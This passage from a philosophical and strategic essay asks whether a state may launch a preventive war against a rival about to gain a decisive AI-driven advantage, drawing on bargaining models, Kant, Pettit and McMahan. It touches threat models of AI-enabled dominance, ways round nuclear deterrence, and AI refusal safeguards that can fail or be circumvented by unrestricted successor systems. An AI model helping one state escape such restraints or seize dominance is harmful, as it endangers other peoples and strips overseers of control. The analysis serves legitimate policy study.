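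B could solve the problem itself if it could commit to going to war next year rather than accepting worse terms, since its bargaining position would then not decline. But if A had become dominant by then, B would be sure to lose, so A would have little reason to believe the threat.

### A worked example

A simplified version of Fearon's model shows how large the danger has to be before B fights. Let everything that A and B dispute be worth 1 in each period, for ever. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ now and p₂ from the next period on, and the winner keeps everything. War costs B a share c of the total. The weight that B gives to all later periods together is d, which leaves 1 − d for the present one. B does better to fight now if

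1 − p₁ − c > (1 − d) + d × max(0, 1 − p₂ − c).

The left side is what B expects from war. The right side is the most that B can expect from waiting: A concedes everything in the present period, and after that leaves B just enough to stop it from fighting. The "max" is there because A can't take more than everything. (Fearon's own formula leaves it out, which makes no difference unless p₂ and c add up to more than 1.)

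Suppose that A and B are evenly matched now but A is certain to be dominant in the next period, so that p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 1. Let c be 0.1 and d be 0.9. War is then worth 0.4 to B, while waiting is worth only 0.1, because B has one good period and then loses everything. B therefore fights, even though A has offered everything it can credibly offer.

Now suppose c rises to 0.45, as a rough stand-in for nuclear retaliation by A. War is then worth 0.05 to B and waiting is still worth 0.1, so B waits. B would go to war only if c were below 0.4. In this example B accepts certain subjection because war would be worse, but a real government might not. Patell and Guest think a state might accept the risk of nuclear escalation to avoid a threat to its sovereignty. Its leaders would in effect be putting c below 0.4 even though A had nuclear weapons.

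Dominance may also never arrive. Suppose it arrives with probability q and the balance of power otherwise stays as it is. With c back at 0.1, waiting is worth 0.46 − 0.36q, so B does better by fighting only if q is more than one in six. If power doesn't shift, A leaves B with 0.4 in each later period, the same as B could get by fighting. Waiting therefore gains B only an extra 0.06, from the generous first period, and it risks losing 0.36. In the earlier example, B gave even odds to each of three conditions and so put its chance of being trampled at 12.5%, which is just low enough for it to wait.

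The threshold depends heavily on how much A concedes. If A concedes only half of what is in dispute in the first period, the threshold falls from one in six to one in thirty-six. A can therefore make itself much safer by conceding more while it is still weak.

### Sudden shifts and slow ones

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that bargaining fails if the shift in power within a single period is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. When a state rises slowly, it can make concessions to its rival at each step, and the rival can still fight at the next step if the concessions stop.

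Suppose that war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake and that both sides care about the future almost as much as the present. By Powell's condition, B will then fight if A's chance of winning is about to rise by more than about 11 percentage points in one period. If A's chance rises from 50% to 100% in ten steps of 5 points, B never has to fight, but if it rises that far in one step, B will fight.

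So if AI speeds up AI research, it may make war more likely even without increasing A's eventual lead. A shorter warning also leaves A less time to make concessions. If the period before the shift is so short that d is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the threshold for q in the worked example falls from one in six to about 1.5%.

Powell also describes a route to war that doesn't require a shift in the balance of power. B may be able to keep up with A only by spending heavily forever. Suppose an even division gives B 0.5, but B's AI project costs it 0.15 in every period. B is left with 0.35, less than the 0.4 it expects from war, so it might fight to end the expense.

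### Uncertainty about what A is doing

In the worked example, A's rise simply happens. In reality A chooses to build its system, and B may not be able to see how far it has got. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied this difference in *Known Unknowns* (2014). If B can see A investing in new military power, B's threat to attack is enough to stop A from investing, and there is neither a shift in power nor a war. (MAIM, or Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposed regime in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, would make a threat of this kind permanent.)

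If A can hide the investment, it may hope to complete it before B can stop it. B knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that A is investing. Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against targets that aren't arming. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

An AI project is probably closer to the hidden case. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, which applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, Delaney points out that satellite images can reveal a data centre's capacity but not the algorithms running in it. Outsiders will know even less if developers keep their best models for internal use. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of it are often wrong. A and B could go to war, each believing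 it had a good chance of winning.

Even if B could see everything A was doing, its threat might not deter A. A has more reason to risk defying B's threat over an AI system than over a bomb, because giving up the AI system would also mean giving up the medicines and economic growth it could produce.

Openness can also increase the risk of war. Delaney expects that common knowledge about AI capabilities would probably reduce the chance of war, but warns that B might become more worried as it learned more. Powell sees something similar in the 1930s, when Britain was unsure at first how much Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As Britain learned more, it became more willing to fight, because it realised that he wanted more than it was willing to give. If B's inspectors find that A really is weeks away from dominance, B will have a stronger reason to attack.

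### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

The worked example assumes A could become certain to win. But if B has nuclear weapons that would survive anything A could do, A can't take everything from B, however good A's AI is. *Superintelligence Strategy* and other works that take a decisive strategic advantage seriously suggest AI might remove this protection. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways some analysts think this could happen. AI might find B's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that A could destroy them, or it might help A build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Delaney thinks a state that alone developed superintelligence would have a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage.

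Fearon himself is one of the main doubters. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he points out that nuclear weapons made it possible for a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. So even if AI made A enormously rich, A could not safely invade a nuclear-armed B.

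Fearon compares wars between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, decided by size, strength and skill. He compares crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side may win if it cares more about what is at stake.

To escape this, A would need either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to disable submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right in an operation that A could never test under real conditions, and Fearon can't see how even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the odds. B could make the task harder with decoys. A might try to disable B's command systems with a cyberattack, but B could cut those systems off from outside networks. Even a successful cyberattack would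 probably disable them only temporarily, so A would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow B's government before B recovered.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder, partly because B doesn't have to use missiles. It could smuggle small nuclear devices into A in advance, much as traffickers bring in huge quantities of drugs despite great efforts to stop them.

Fearon objects to the reply that a superintelligent system would find the smuggled bombs too. If people may imagine any capability that the laws of physics allow, no policy can protect against it. The only rational course would be to destroy all such research immediately, everywhere, because nobody could trust even their own government with the result. So if B has its own AI project, it can't use the most extreme assumptions about AI to justify attacking A's project while continuing its own.

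Other sceptics reach similar conclusions. Patell and Guest cite Coates, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani, for the view that A would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require meeting many demanding technical conditions. A commenter on Delaney's essay who had looked into the question puts the chance of a decisive advantage below 10%, for much the same reasons.

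Both this estimate and Delaney's apply to a state that is already the only one with superintelligence. Suppose B thinks there is a one in three chance that A will reach that position. If A would then have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, q would be one in six, which is the threshold in the worked example when c is 0.1. If the chance were 10%, q would be one in thirty. B's decision could therefore depend on a technical disagreement that nobody can settle by experiment.

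The sceptics' doubts about a sudden, risk-free victory over a well-armed nuclear power are more convincing than the case for one. But Fearon's argument offers little reassurance to most states, because they have no nuclear weapons. It also assumes that B can adapt in time. Fearon accepts that AI might weaken existing nuclear forces and that the speed of B's response would depend on its politics and organisation. Some countermeasures are themselves dangerous, such as missiles that need no contact with their commanders after launch.

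### What leaders believe

Even if Fearon is right, B may attack because its leaders disagree with him. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash ask whether advanced AI could tempt states to go to war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. They identify variables that shape the pressure for preventive attack and use them to analyse the development of AI that can match or exceed human abilities. They find that the risk depends heavily on whether leaders believe AI will be very powerful.

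In the worked example, B's leaders would have to believe that A's advantage would be large, come soon and last, and that an attack could prevent it without doing B more harm than it could bear. Doubt about any of these makes attacking less attractive. This may be why some researchers think such a war is unlikely. In another article, Burdette and three co-authors argue that AI probably won't cause the next big war. Patell and Guest put that article at the low end of the range of estimates and *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end.

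Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, likewise warns that fear of a disarming first strike could lead to an attack even if such a strike was a fantasy. Two other contributors disagree about how a faster AI race would affect this fear. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows what rivals have, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks that speed leads competitors to neglect safety, and that a state which expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may feel it must strike first. Powell's condition supports Brundage on the risk of war, because a faster race would make the shift in power more abrupt, even though it would shorten the period of confusion.

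A second commenter on Delaney's essay suggests that B's leaders may never notice a moment of decision, because even superintelligence might look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses arriving gradually, as they did with computers. That may prove true, but leaders already talk about AI in more dramatic terms. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If B's government took this literally, it could easily believe that it was about to lose.

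### Making restraint credible

Mueller distinguishes three ways to avert an attack on an AI project: making the attack likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and making the status quo more attractive to the rival. Patell and Guest explore restraint by the United States, which is an example of the third, though they do not claim it is the best option. The difficulty is convincing the rival that the United States will restrain itself.

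Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. The power shift problem is that a penalty that would hurt A today may mean very little to A once it is dominant. The type shift problem is that A's intentions may change, because new leaders take office or the existing ones find that they like power. Under the threshold from their model, if being trampled is ten times as bad as war, B can tolerate a 10% chance of such a change. If each change of government in A carries a 5% risk of bringing in someone aggressive, the total risk is just under 10% after two changes and about 14% after three.

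Some costly signals wouldn't prove that A has good intentions. An aggressive A would be at least as willing as a restrained one to spend a great deal of money on a peaceful gesture, for example, since it has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it is dominant. Patell and Guest show that costs can't distinguish a restrained A from an aggressive one if A bears them whatever it does later.

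A penalty that A suffers only if it breaks its word is more promising. In their model, this works if the penalty is at least as large as an aggressive A's gain from exploiting its advantage. Both kinds of A would then behave well, so B wouldn't need to know which one it faced. The usual penalty is loss of reputation, but that's probably too small here. A's voters may not mind if their government breaks a promise to an enemy, and other states may no longer be able to punish it. Fearon makes a related point with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. Neither can rely on punishing the other for treachery later, because the victim would be dead.

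A could instead give a third party something valuable to hold, which A would lose if it broke its word. Patell and Guest suggest computer chips, which A could keep using remotely while they were in a country that could seize or destroy them. The stake would have to be enormous, though, since advanced AI might make A so rich that it could easily afford the loss. Once dominant, A might also take the chips back by force.

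Patell and Guest also describe a more ambitious option, foreclosure guarantees, which would make trampling difficult or impossible. A might build AI systems that refused to help attack other states, or weapons that could fire only in response to aggression. If B were certain that these guarantees worked, it would have nothing to fear. But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably, and B would also have to be sure that A had no secret systems without the restriction. A restricted system might also help build an unrestricted successor, or do ordinary scientific research that led to new weapons. Simple limits would be easier to implement and check. For example, disabling a missile in B's airspace requires only the missile's location, but ensuring that a weapon can never strike first requires a way to determine who started the war.

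AI itself might eventually help. Rendall and colleagues mention that it could let states make binding commitments, and Delaney hopes for lie detection good enough to show whether leaders intend to keep their treaties. However, a state that could bind itself would be easier to blackmail. Patell and Guest worry that rivals might start by demanding respect for their sovereignty, which is reasonable, and go on to demand much more.

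The measures the United States could start on now are modest. It could give Congress more control over first strikes, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI systems should behave. Patell and Guest don't think any of these would be enough alone. Some could backfire, since new rules for secret AI weapons might lead rivals to think such weapons were coming.

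These measures would do little if B were sure that A would become dominant and wanted to use that dominance against B, but B is unlikely to be sure of either. Suppose that in the worked example, with c at 0.1, B puts the chance of A's dominance at 50%, and that a restrained A would leave B as well off as if power had not shifted. B would then wait as long as it thought A was at least two-thirds likely to show restraint. Modest measures could plausibly raise B's estimate from 60% to 70%, which would be enough to prevent the war.

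Fearon describes another option, in which A limits its new strength or gives some of it away. In classical balance-of-power politics, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains, and sometimes did. A could do something similar by sharing its finished system or supplying B with chips. Export controls that kept chips from B would widen the gap. Sharing would reduce B's need to trust A's future intentions, because A would have less power to abuse. But B might use what it received to overtake A, and A would then face a rival that couldn't bind itself.

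## Whether dominance is an injury before any attack

The commitment problem can explain why B attacks a blameless A, but it doesn't give B a just cause. For that, A must have wronged B or be about to. Vattel thought that growth in power alone wrongs nobody. B's best reply is that dominance is more than growth, because a state that can no longer resist another has already lost its freedom. The argument has four premises:

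1. Anyone subject to another's unchecked power is unfree, whatever the other does with that power.
2. A people has a claim against outsiders that they not make it unfree.
3. An actor about to gain irresistible power is about to violate that claim.
4. A people may use force to stop such a violation, if nothing less would work and the harm is proportionate.

If all four claims are true, B may use force against A when the conditions in the fourth are met. B's attack would still be preventive, but B would be defending something that A was about to take away. The argument also avoids the difficulty that only a capability is near, not an attack, because if unchecked power is itself the wrong, the wrong begins on the day A finishes its system.

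### Kant on menacing power

Immanuel Kant accepted something like the first premise. He thought people have only one innate right, which is independence from constraint by another's choice, as far as this is compatible with everyone else's. A slave with a kind master lacks this independence even when the master gives no orders.

In section 56 of the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), Kant takes a similar view of states. He says that a state can threaten another by arming, or merely by gaining territory that makes it formidably powerful. The stronger state's condition can injure the weaker one before the stronger has done anything, and in a state of nature the weaker one may attack. Kant derives the right to a balance of power from this. He is more permissive here than Vattel, who required some sign of bad character.

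B would have to stretch the passage a little, because Kant had conquests and inheritances in mind and A is building something at home. His restriction to a state of nature matters more. He means a condition in which no shared law governs the parties, and he thinks states in it are at war even when nobody is fighting. In section 54 he says that they do each other no injustice by staying in this condition as long as none of them wants anything better. But he also says that the condition itself is wrong in the highest degree, and that they have a duty to leave it by forming a federation.

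Two years earlier, in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace*, Kant had condemned the same policy. Under his test of publicity, a state acts unjustly if announcing the rule it follows would defeat its own purpose. Suppose a weak state announces that it will attack any neighbour that becomes strong enough to oppress it. The strong neighbour will attack first or divide any alliance against it. Because the announcement would bring about what the weak state feared, Kant concludes that the rule is unjust. He also lists, among the tricks of dishonest politicians, treating a peaceful state's probable future superiority as a legal ground for destroying it.

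The two texts are easier to reconcile than they look. The publicity test belongs to public law, which for Kant presupposes some law-governed condition among states, whereas section 56 describes what states may do without one. A and B have signed treaties and belong to the United Nations, but no court could make A stop. Their situation is somewhere between the two, and neither text clearly settles it.

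The test also depends on a prediction about how the stronger state will react. B's announcement might deter A if B could watch the project and reliably stop it. But AI projects are hard to observe, so A would more probably hide its work and hurry, and Kant's prediction holds up fairly well. Passing the test proves little, however, because, as Kant points out, a state with decidedly superior power has no need to conceal its plans. Once A was dominant, it could publish almost any rule it liked and still pass.

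### Pettit on free peoples

The philosopher Philip Pettit has developed the first two premises in much more detail. He works in the republican tradition, which goes back to Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Its central concept is domination, which means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, even if the other never uses it. A's dominant position would subject B to domination in this sense.

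Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, holds that one party dominates another in a choice to the extent that it can intentionally interfere with the other's options without the other's permission or control. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, or lying about it. In the extreme case, the dominating party can interfere without loss, difficulty or opposition, which nearly describes a decisive strategic advantage.

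Freedom therefore requires not only that nobody interferes with you, but also that nobody could interfere at will if you chose differently or if they turned hostile. Under Pettit's rough "eyeball test", people are free if they can look others in the eye without reason for fear or deference. A benevolent despot's subjects fail this test with respect to the despot, even if he protects them perfectly from one another, because he serves them well by choice and nothing forces him to continue.

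Pettit extends this from persons to peoples, by which he means the citizens in whose name a state acts. He wants each people to control its own state, and no people to be dominated by another state, an international agency or a multinational company. These aims belong to one ideal, because if another state can overrule a people's parliament whenever it likes, that people no longer controls the laws it lives under, however good its own constitution is.

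Pettit's earlier article *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010) adds the condition that the dominating party has desires about what the other chooses. On this version, A might not dominate B if it wanted only medicines and didn't care what B did. But a government that depends on trade and has borders to protect nearly always cares what other governments do, so the condition would rarely exempt A.

Pettit also thinks that only states that represent their people are entitled to non-domination by outsiders. *The Domination of States* (2016) disputes this, arguing that whoever dominates a state also dominates its people, at least in their power to establish their own political order. So if B is a dictatorship, its rulers may deserve no protection for their own sake, but its people would still lose something if A became dominant, because they could then replace the dictatorship only if A tolerated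 it.

Not everything B stands to lose gives it grounds for complaint. Pettit holds that a free person is free in the choices that everyone can enjoy at the same time, which rules out the freedom to interfere arbitrarily with others. If the same holds for states, B can't complain about losing first place or the ability to bully its neighbours.

### From a claim to a right to fight

Pettit calls his two ideals relatively utopian because the actual world falls far short of them. The remedies he proposes in the 2010 article are international bodies and alliances among weaker states, not attacks on stronger ones. B has to show that domination is the kind of wrong that can justify killing people, which Pettit's argument does not establish. Many wrongs do not justify killing. For example, if A broke a trade agreement, B would have a legitimate grievance but no right to bomb A.

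B could appeal to what philosophers of war call a bloodless invasion, in which an army crosses B's border to take over the government and will kill people only if they resist. Most people think B may fight back, even though nobody would die if it surrendered. This suggests that self-government can be worth defending with lethal force. B can add that A's system would let A end B's self-government without sending an army.

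The comparison is good but imperfect, because the invaders take control, whereas A only becomes able to. B's parliament would still sit and its courts would still decide cases, though a republican would reply that this would last only as long as A allowed it. Depending on A's permission is a serious loss, but a smaller one than occupation, so B would need a stronger case for causing deaths to avoid it.

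The third premise also has a gap, because B's becoming unfree doesn't show that A has wronged B. If a billionaire moves to a small town and could now ruin anyone in it, the townspeople may be less free in the republican sense, but it's odd to say that he injured them by moving there. It would be less odd if they asked him to accept some ordinary limits on what he could do to them and he refused.

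Kant's remark about states that want nothing better suggests how to repair the premise: A wrongs others if it is about to gain irresistible power over them and refuses to put that power under any check in which they share. B would then have to propose a check before it could complain. Its proposal would resemble Vattel's demand for guarantees, except that B could make it even if A had no record of wrongdoing. Kant would not have let B go to war over a refusal. He thought that an individual in a state of nature may force a neighbour to join him under common laws, but that states may not do this to each other, because each already has a lawful constitution.

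### A benevolent hegemon

Suppose A finishes its system, gives away the medicines and interferes with nobody for fifty years. B's people become healthier and richer, but they depend on A's goodwill just as the despot's subjects depend on his. Some governments may have to gamble on this outcome. In a post on the online forum LessWrong, eva b describes a "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power that can't compete in AI allies itself with a superpower and hopes the superpower will respect its sovereignty after gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

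Some doubt that the vassal would have much to complain about if it won this wager. Rendall and colleagues cite an article by Morgan Luck on why being dominated by a friendly super-AI might not be so bad. A government would be a less dependable master than the AI Luck has in mind, because elections and coups replace governments, but the argument also applies to a state that could be relied on.

On the republican view, B has a complaint even here, but it may not be strong enough to justify a war. If B knew that A would never interfere, a war could save B only from domination itself. If that war would kill 10,000 people, B would have to believe that fifty years of unused power over it was worse than those deaths, and few people would accept that. In reality B can't be sure of A, and the chance of later abuse makes the complaint much stronger. But most of its strength then comes from (1 − π)V,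 the expected loss in the calculation based on Patell and Guest's model, so the argument from domination adds less than it first seemed to.

### A lead that rivals can copy

Suppose B could match A's system within six months. Until then A could interfere with B, so by Pettit's definition A would dominate B, though not fully, because B could punish A afterwards. This domination looks too slight and too brief to justify a war, especially as B could end it by catching up.

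B first has to ask why the lead is temporary. Rendall and colleagues report the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. If A can't keep its secrets, B can catch up without A's permission. But a think-tank review, IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, includes the argument that a side with a large enough lead could interfere with its adversaries' AI development while it built up a decisive military advantage. If A could do this but chose not to, B could catch up only as long as A allowed it, so A would still dominate B.

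The length of A's lead matters less than whether A could extend it. B has a much weaker complaint about a two-year lead that A cannot prolong than about a six-month lead that A could make permanent.

### A permanent lead under binding limits

In the last case, A will always have the best AI, but it has accepted limits that it cannot break. If these limits hold, A lacks the unchecked power that republicans object to. It is very strong but, strictly speaking, not dominant, because others can still resist it. The same reasoning explains why citizens need not consider themselves slaves of a police force that could easily overpower them.

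Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh (2024) treat the control of superintelligence as a matter of public safety and republican constitutionalism. Their approach comes from an older tradition that Deudney traced in *Bounding Power*, which Inoguchi (2008) welcomed in a review as part of a renaissance of classical political theory in the study of world politics. Republican security theory, as Deudney calls it, holds that people are unsafe both when nothing restrains the violence around them and when a single ruler holds all the power to restrain it. Its remedy is several centres of power that restrain one another, so that safety doesn't depend on finding a good ruler.

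For a superintelligent system, such a constitution might require separate bodies to approve each large training run, inspect the system and authorise any military use, with none able to act alone. This would be more reassuring than a promise by A's president. But Deudney and Singh also write, in a sentence that Rendall and colleagues quote, that an artificial superintelligence would have "the powers that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". A constitution may not be able to constrain such a system. A court can order the people running the system to stop, but it can't enforce the order if the system lets them defy the army too. Inspectors can't check a system whose workings they don't understand. And limits accepted by a private developer may not bind its government once the government seizes the system.

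A's constitution might protect A's citizens from their government without protecting B. Parliament had successfully limited the British crown's power, but the American colonists had no seats in Parliament. Limits on A's power resolve B's complaint only if A cannot repeal them alone and B has some share in enforcing them. For example, B might sit on a body that must consent before the system can run certain operations. Of the forms of restraint that Patell and Guest discuss, only foreclosure guarantees would come close to this standard.

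If A accepted limits that met the standard and B attacked anyway, B could no longer say that it was defending its freedom.

### Large coalitions and small states

The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) that nobody could be free in Pettit's sense. For any person, there is some group of others large enough to do what it likes to them. Laws don't remove this power, because a large enough group could ignore or change them, so everyone always depends on others' restraint. If the same argument applies to states, B was unfree long before A started its project, because the rest of the world could already have overwhelmed it. A's project would then not take B's freedom away.

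B can reply that, on Pettit's account, only agents can dominate. A state is an agent because it has goals and a way of deciding how to pursue them. The other states taken together are not an agent, since they would first have to agree on what they wanted, and B could bargain with some of them or set them against one another. But A has one government and may soon need very few people's cooperation to act.

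This reply shows that A's system would make a real difference, but it also makes it harder for B to say that a violation is about to happen, as opposed to gradually becoming more complete. If B is protected from the coalition only because coalitions are hard to organise, then freedom depends on how difficult interference would be, and there may be no sharp line that A crosses on a particular day.

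Small states pose a harder problem. Costa Rica has no army, and the United States could occupy it quickly. Hardly anyone thinks this gives Costa Rica a just cause for attacking the United States, although section 56 of the *Doctrine of Right*, read literally, comes close to implying it. If a people already under another's power has no right to fight on that ground, it would be strange for a people to have a right to fight to avoid falling under that power.

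Suppose Costa Rica's engineers discovered a way to destroy most of the American armed forces' equipment at once, with a few dozen deaths. The attack would still seem outrageous even though it could succeed, which counts against the view that Costa Rica has a just cause and merely lacks any prospect of success.

A better answer is that the United States' power over Costa Rica is great but constrained. If it invaded, it would lose allies and trade, many of its own citizens would object, and other great powers might exploit the situation. Small states have long protected themselves by playing stronger ones off against each other. If A gained a decisive strategic advantage, no state could turn to another power for protection.

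The answer works, but it narrows the argument a good deal. Ordinary inequality between states, even when severe, doesn't justify force. Only domination that is nearly complete and likely to last could, and B would have to show that A's system would produce it. That brings back the technical disputes about submarines, missile defences and countermeasures that the appeal to freedom seemed to avoid.

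### When the preventer becomes dominant

Suppose state A is three months from finishing its system, state B is nine months away and state C is eighteen. If nobody interferes, A will finish six months ahead of B. But B destroys A's data centres, which sets A back two years. B now finishes first, nine months ahead of C and eighteen months ahead of A. The strike has replaced a leader that was six months ahead with one that is nine months ahead, and the new leader has just shown that it is willing to use force to keep others from catching up.

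C now has the same complaint B had, and more evidence for it. According to the argument in the IAPS review, a dominant state can be expected to do to its rivals what B did to A. Any state that can reliably stop AI projects anywhere in the world already has a great deal of unchecked power over everyone else, so others have more reason to fear B as it gets better at prevention.

B could reply that it will stop its own project too. Kant's rules for war, in section 57 of the *Doctrine of Right*, would require something like this. A state may fight to keep what belongs to it, but not to gain a position from which it threatens others. It may not subjugate the enemy, and it must fight in a way that leaves a lawful peace possible afterwards. By this standard, B could not disable A's system and then continue its own project.

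But C has no more reason to trust B's promise than B had to trust A's. The commitment problem has simply changed hands.

A coalition might do better than B alone. According to eva b, most middle powers have an interest in acting together to deter and prevent the development of superintelligence. Members that couldn't build such a system would have less to gain from stopping A and taking its place, and they could watch one another. But a coalition strong enough to halt any project is an organised agent, so Pettit's answer to Simpson doesn't cover it, and states outside it could fairly ask who checks it.

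The limits on the attacker would therefore have to be in place first. Before attacking A's data centres, B would need to stop its own training runs, admit inspectors from C and give other states some control over its chips. A government willing to do all this would also have something worth offering A in exchange for the same restraint.

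## Who may be harmed, and on what evidence

Suppose B accepts all these limits and A's dominance really would wrong B's people. If B bombs A's data centre, it will kill technicians and guards who make no decisions for A, and it needs a justification for killing those people in particular. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* (2006), the philosopher Jeff McMahan criticises the American government's 2002 case for preventive war because the government focused on the fears of the threatened state and left out what the targets must have done to lose their protection from attack.

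### Liability and necessity

A person is liable to a harm if, through his own conduct, he has lost the right not to have it inflicted on him for a given purpose. If a man is trying to murder you and only killing him will stop him, he is liable to be killed, and you do not wrong him by killing him.

Necessity can also justify harming people who have lost no rights, if nothing else will prevent something much worse. The victims are still wronged, and whoever harms them owes them compensation. McMahan's later essay, *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, explains how much weaker this justification is. You may kill several murderers to save one victim, but killing bystanders as a side effect requires saving more people than you kill, and killing them as a means requires saving substantially more.

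Two of McMahan's invented cases show what liability requires. In the first, you have an illness that will paralyse you in about a week. An old enemy has written a plan in his diary to kill you in hospital, and the police think you are deluded. McMahan believes you may kill him now if you have no other way to survive. In the second, a five-year-old has a combination of genes that makes him more than 99% likely to become a serial killer. It might be permissible to lock him up for life, but this would wrong him, and society would have to make his life as normal and happy as it could.

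The evidence against the child may well be better than the evidence against your enemy, but only the enemy has done something that puts you in danger. So someone can be liable before an attack is under way or about to begin, but a reliable prediction that they will attack does not make them liable. McMahan thinks that merely forming the intention to kill you would make someone liable, since it raises your risk, though he admits this is unorthodox.

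### Soldiers who have no plan to attack

A preventive attack on a government planning aggression kills soldiers in their barracks, who may know nothing of the plan, and seldom reaches the people who made it. These soldiers seem rather like the child, which is why Walzer objected to killing soldiers who had threatened no one.

McMahan first considers whether soldiers are liable because they would obey an order to fight an unjust war. He rejects this, because Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s showed that most people will obey an authority that tells them to harm someone, and most people are not liable to preventive attack. His better answer is that soldiers have taken a risk with other people's lives by joining an army. In the later essay he gives three conditions that can together make them liable:

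- they chose to join, even if under some pressure;
- they would fight if ordered to;
- their government will order them to fight an unjust war unless someone prevents it.

A soldier might have joined for admirable reasons, believing on good evidence that his country would fight only just wars. McMahan argues that he is not to blame, because his evidence was good, but that he is still liable to attack, because his belief was false and everyone knows that soldiers often end up in unjust wars. This is harsh, and some readers will feel that it punishes bad luck. Liability is also a matter of degree. A conscript bears much less responsibility than a volunteer, so an attack on conscripts has to meet a stricter test of proportionality.

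Some of the soldiers in any barracks would have refused the order or left the army before it came, so they aren't liable to attack. McMahan compares them to hostages whom the enemy has dressed in its own uniforms. A pilot who bombs the whole group need not intend to kill the hostages, but he has to count them as innocent people killed as a side effect.

All of this depends on the third condition, which A's soldiers do not meet. A's government has no plan to attack anyone, so the soldiers have not contributed to one by enlisting. B would have to rely on necessity instead, and McMahan thinks the harm prevented by a war would then have to be "near-apocalyptic" to outweigh the certain deaths after being discounted for uncertainty.

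David Rodin objects to the whole method of arguing from individuals to armies. According to McMahan's *War as Self-Defense*, Rodin observes that soldiers in a defensive war may use force against people who pose no imminent threat to anyone, for example by bombing troops asleep far behind the front. Private self-defence does not ordinarily permit this, so Rodin doubts that national defence is just many individuals defending themselves together. If he is right, B cannot derive a right to bomb A from the case of the paralysed patient. McMahan can answer that the patient's case shows self-defence does not require an imminent threat. But if B relies on that answer, it must show that the people it kills are liable, as the patient's enemy was.

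### A permission that every rival could use

David Luban argues in *Preventive War* (2004) that the ban on using force first is justified because it prevents wars, not because it protects sovereignty. A general permission to fight preventively would make war too frequent, since every state with a rival could invoke it. It would also give rivals more reason to strike first, as Kant's publicity test implies.

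Luban allows preventive war against serious threats from rogue states, roughly those with aggressive aims. McMahan doubts that governments would apply any such exception honestly. The US government's main charges against Iraq in 2003 were that it had terrible weapons, a recent history of aggression and a habit of making threats, and he says that all three were also true of the United States. He concedes that Luban can reply to the charge of inconsistency by arguing that states may not be morally equal in the way people are.

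The abstract of a 2016 Russian translation of Luban's article excludes two kinds of threat from the exception. The first is a threat to a country's interest in a rising standard of living, so B could not attack just because A's system was about to bankrupt B's industries. The second is a threat whose gravity does not come from the target's deliberate acts. A is not a rogue state on the facts so far, and the second exclusion may also apply if B's subjection would be only a side effect of A's search for cures.

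Others have defended compromises similar to Luban's. According to Byrne's review, four essays in *Preemption* (2007), which Rodin edited with Henry Shue, accept preventive war within limits. Allen Buchanan's essay requires effective institutions to regulate such wars. Shue sets conditions for an early attack, but Byrne considers them impossible to meet.

### What B must be justified in believing

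Even a sound exception for preventive action is useless if nobody can tell when it applies. Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, argues that the morality of striking first depends on what the attacker is justified in believing. The threat to the nation must be substantial, an attack must be certain to come eventually, that attack must be unjust, and waiting for it must seriously increase the danger. The government must also have strong evidence for each of these conditions, and feeling certain does not count as evidence.

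Dipert also requires the government to have good reason to trust its sources, based on how often they have been right before. People usually learn more as time passes, he argues, so a state that attacks early gives up its chance to discover a mistake. It therefore needs better evidence than a state that attacks late, unless delay would be very harmful.

As a practical check, he suggests that a state show its evidence to like-minded governments that have their own intelligence services. If they remain unconvinced, the state probably doesn't have enough. B could show its file on A to several friendly states, preferably ones with no AI project that would gain from A's failure.

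Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, goes further and drops the imminence requirement altogether. In one of his cases, a state has a 5% chance of being attacked in three days. In another, the chance is 95% but the attack is ten years away. In both, the state can defend itself only by striking now. Vergara thinks the distant threat justifies force and the near one doesn't, although a test of imminence would imply the opposite. He suspects that theorists were misled by what Derek Parfit called the bias towards the near, the habit of caring less about something merely because it is further off.

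Vergara then redefines pre-emption as action against a highly certain violation of rights, and prevention as action against an uncertain one. He concludes that prevention is never justified, partly because people have a duty not to impose serious risks on others, which drunk drivers violate. His cases are persuasive, but he doesn't say how much certainty is enough, and a ten-year forecast about a foreign government will rarely deserve 95% confidence.

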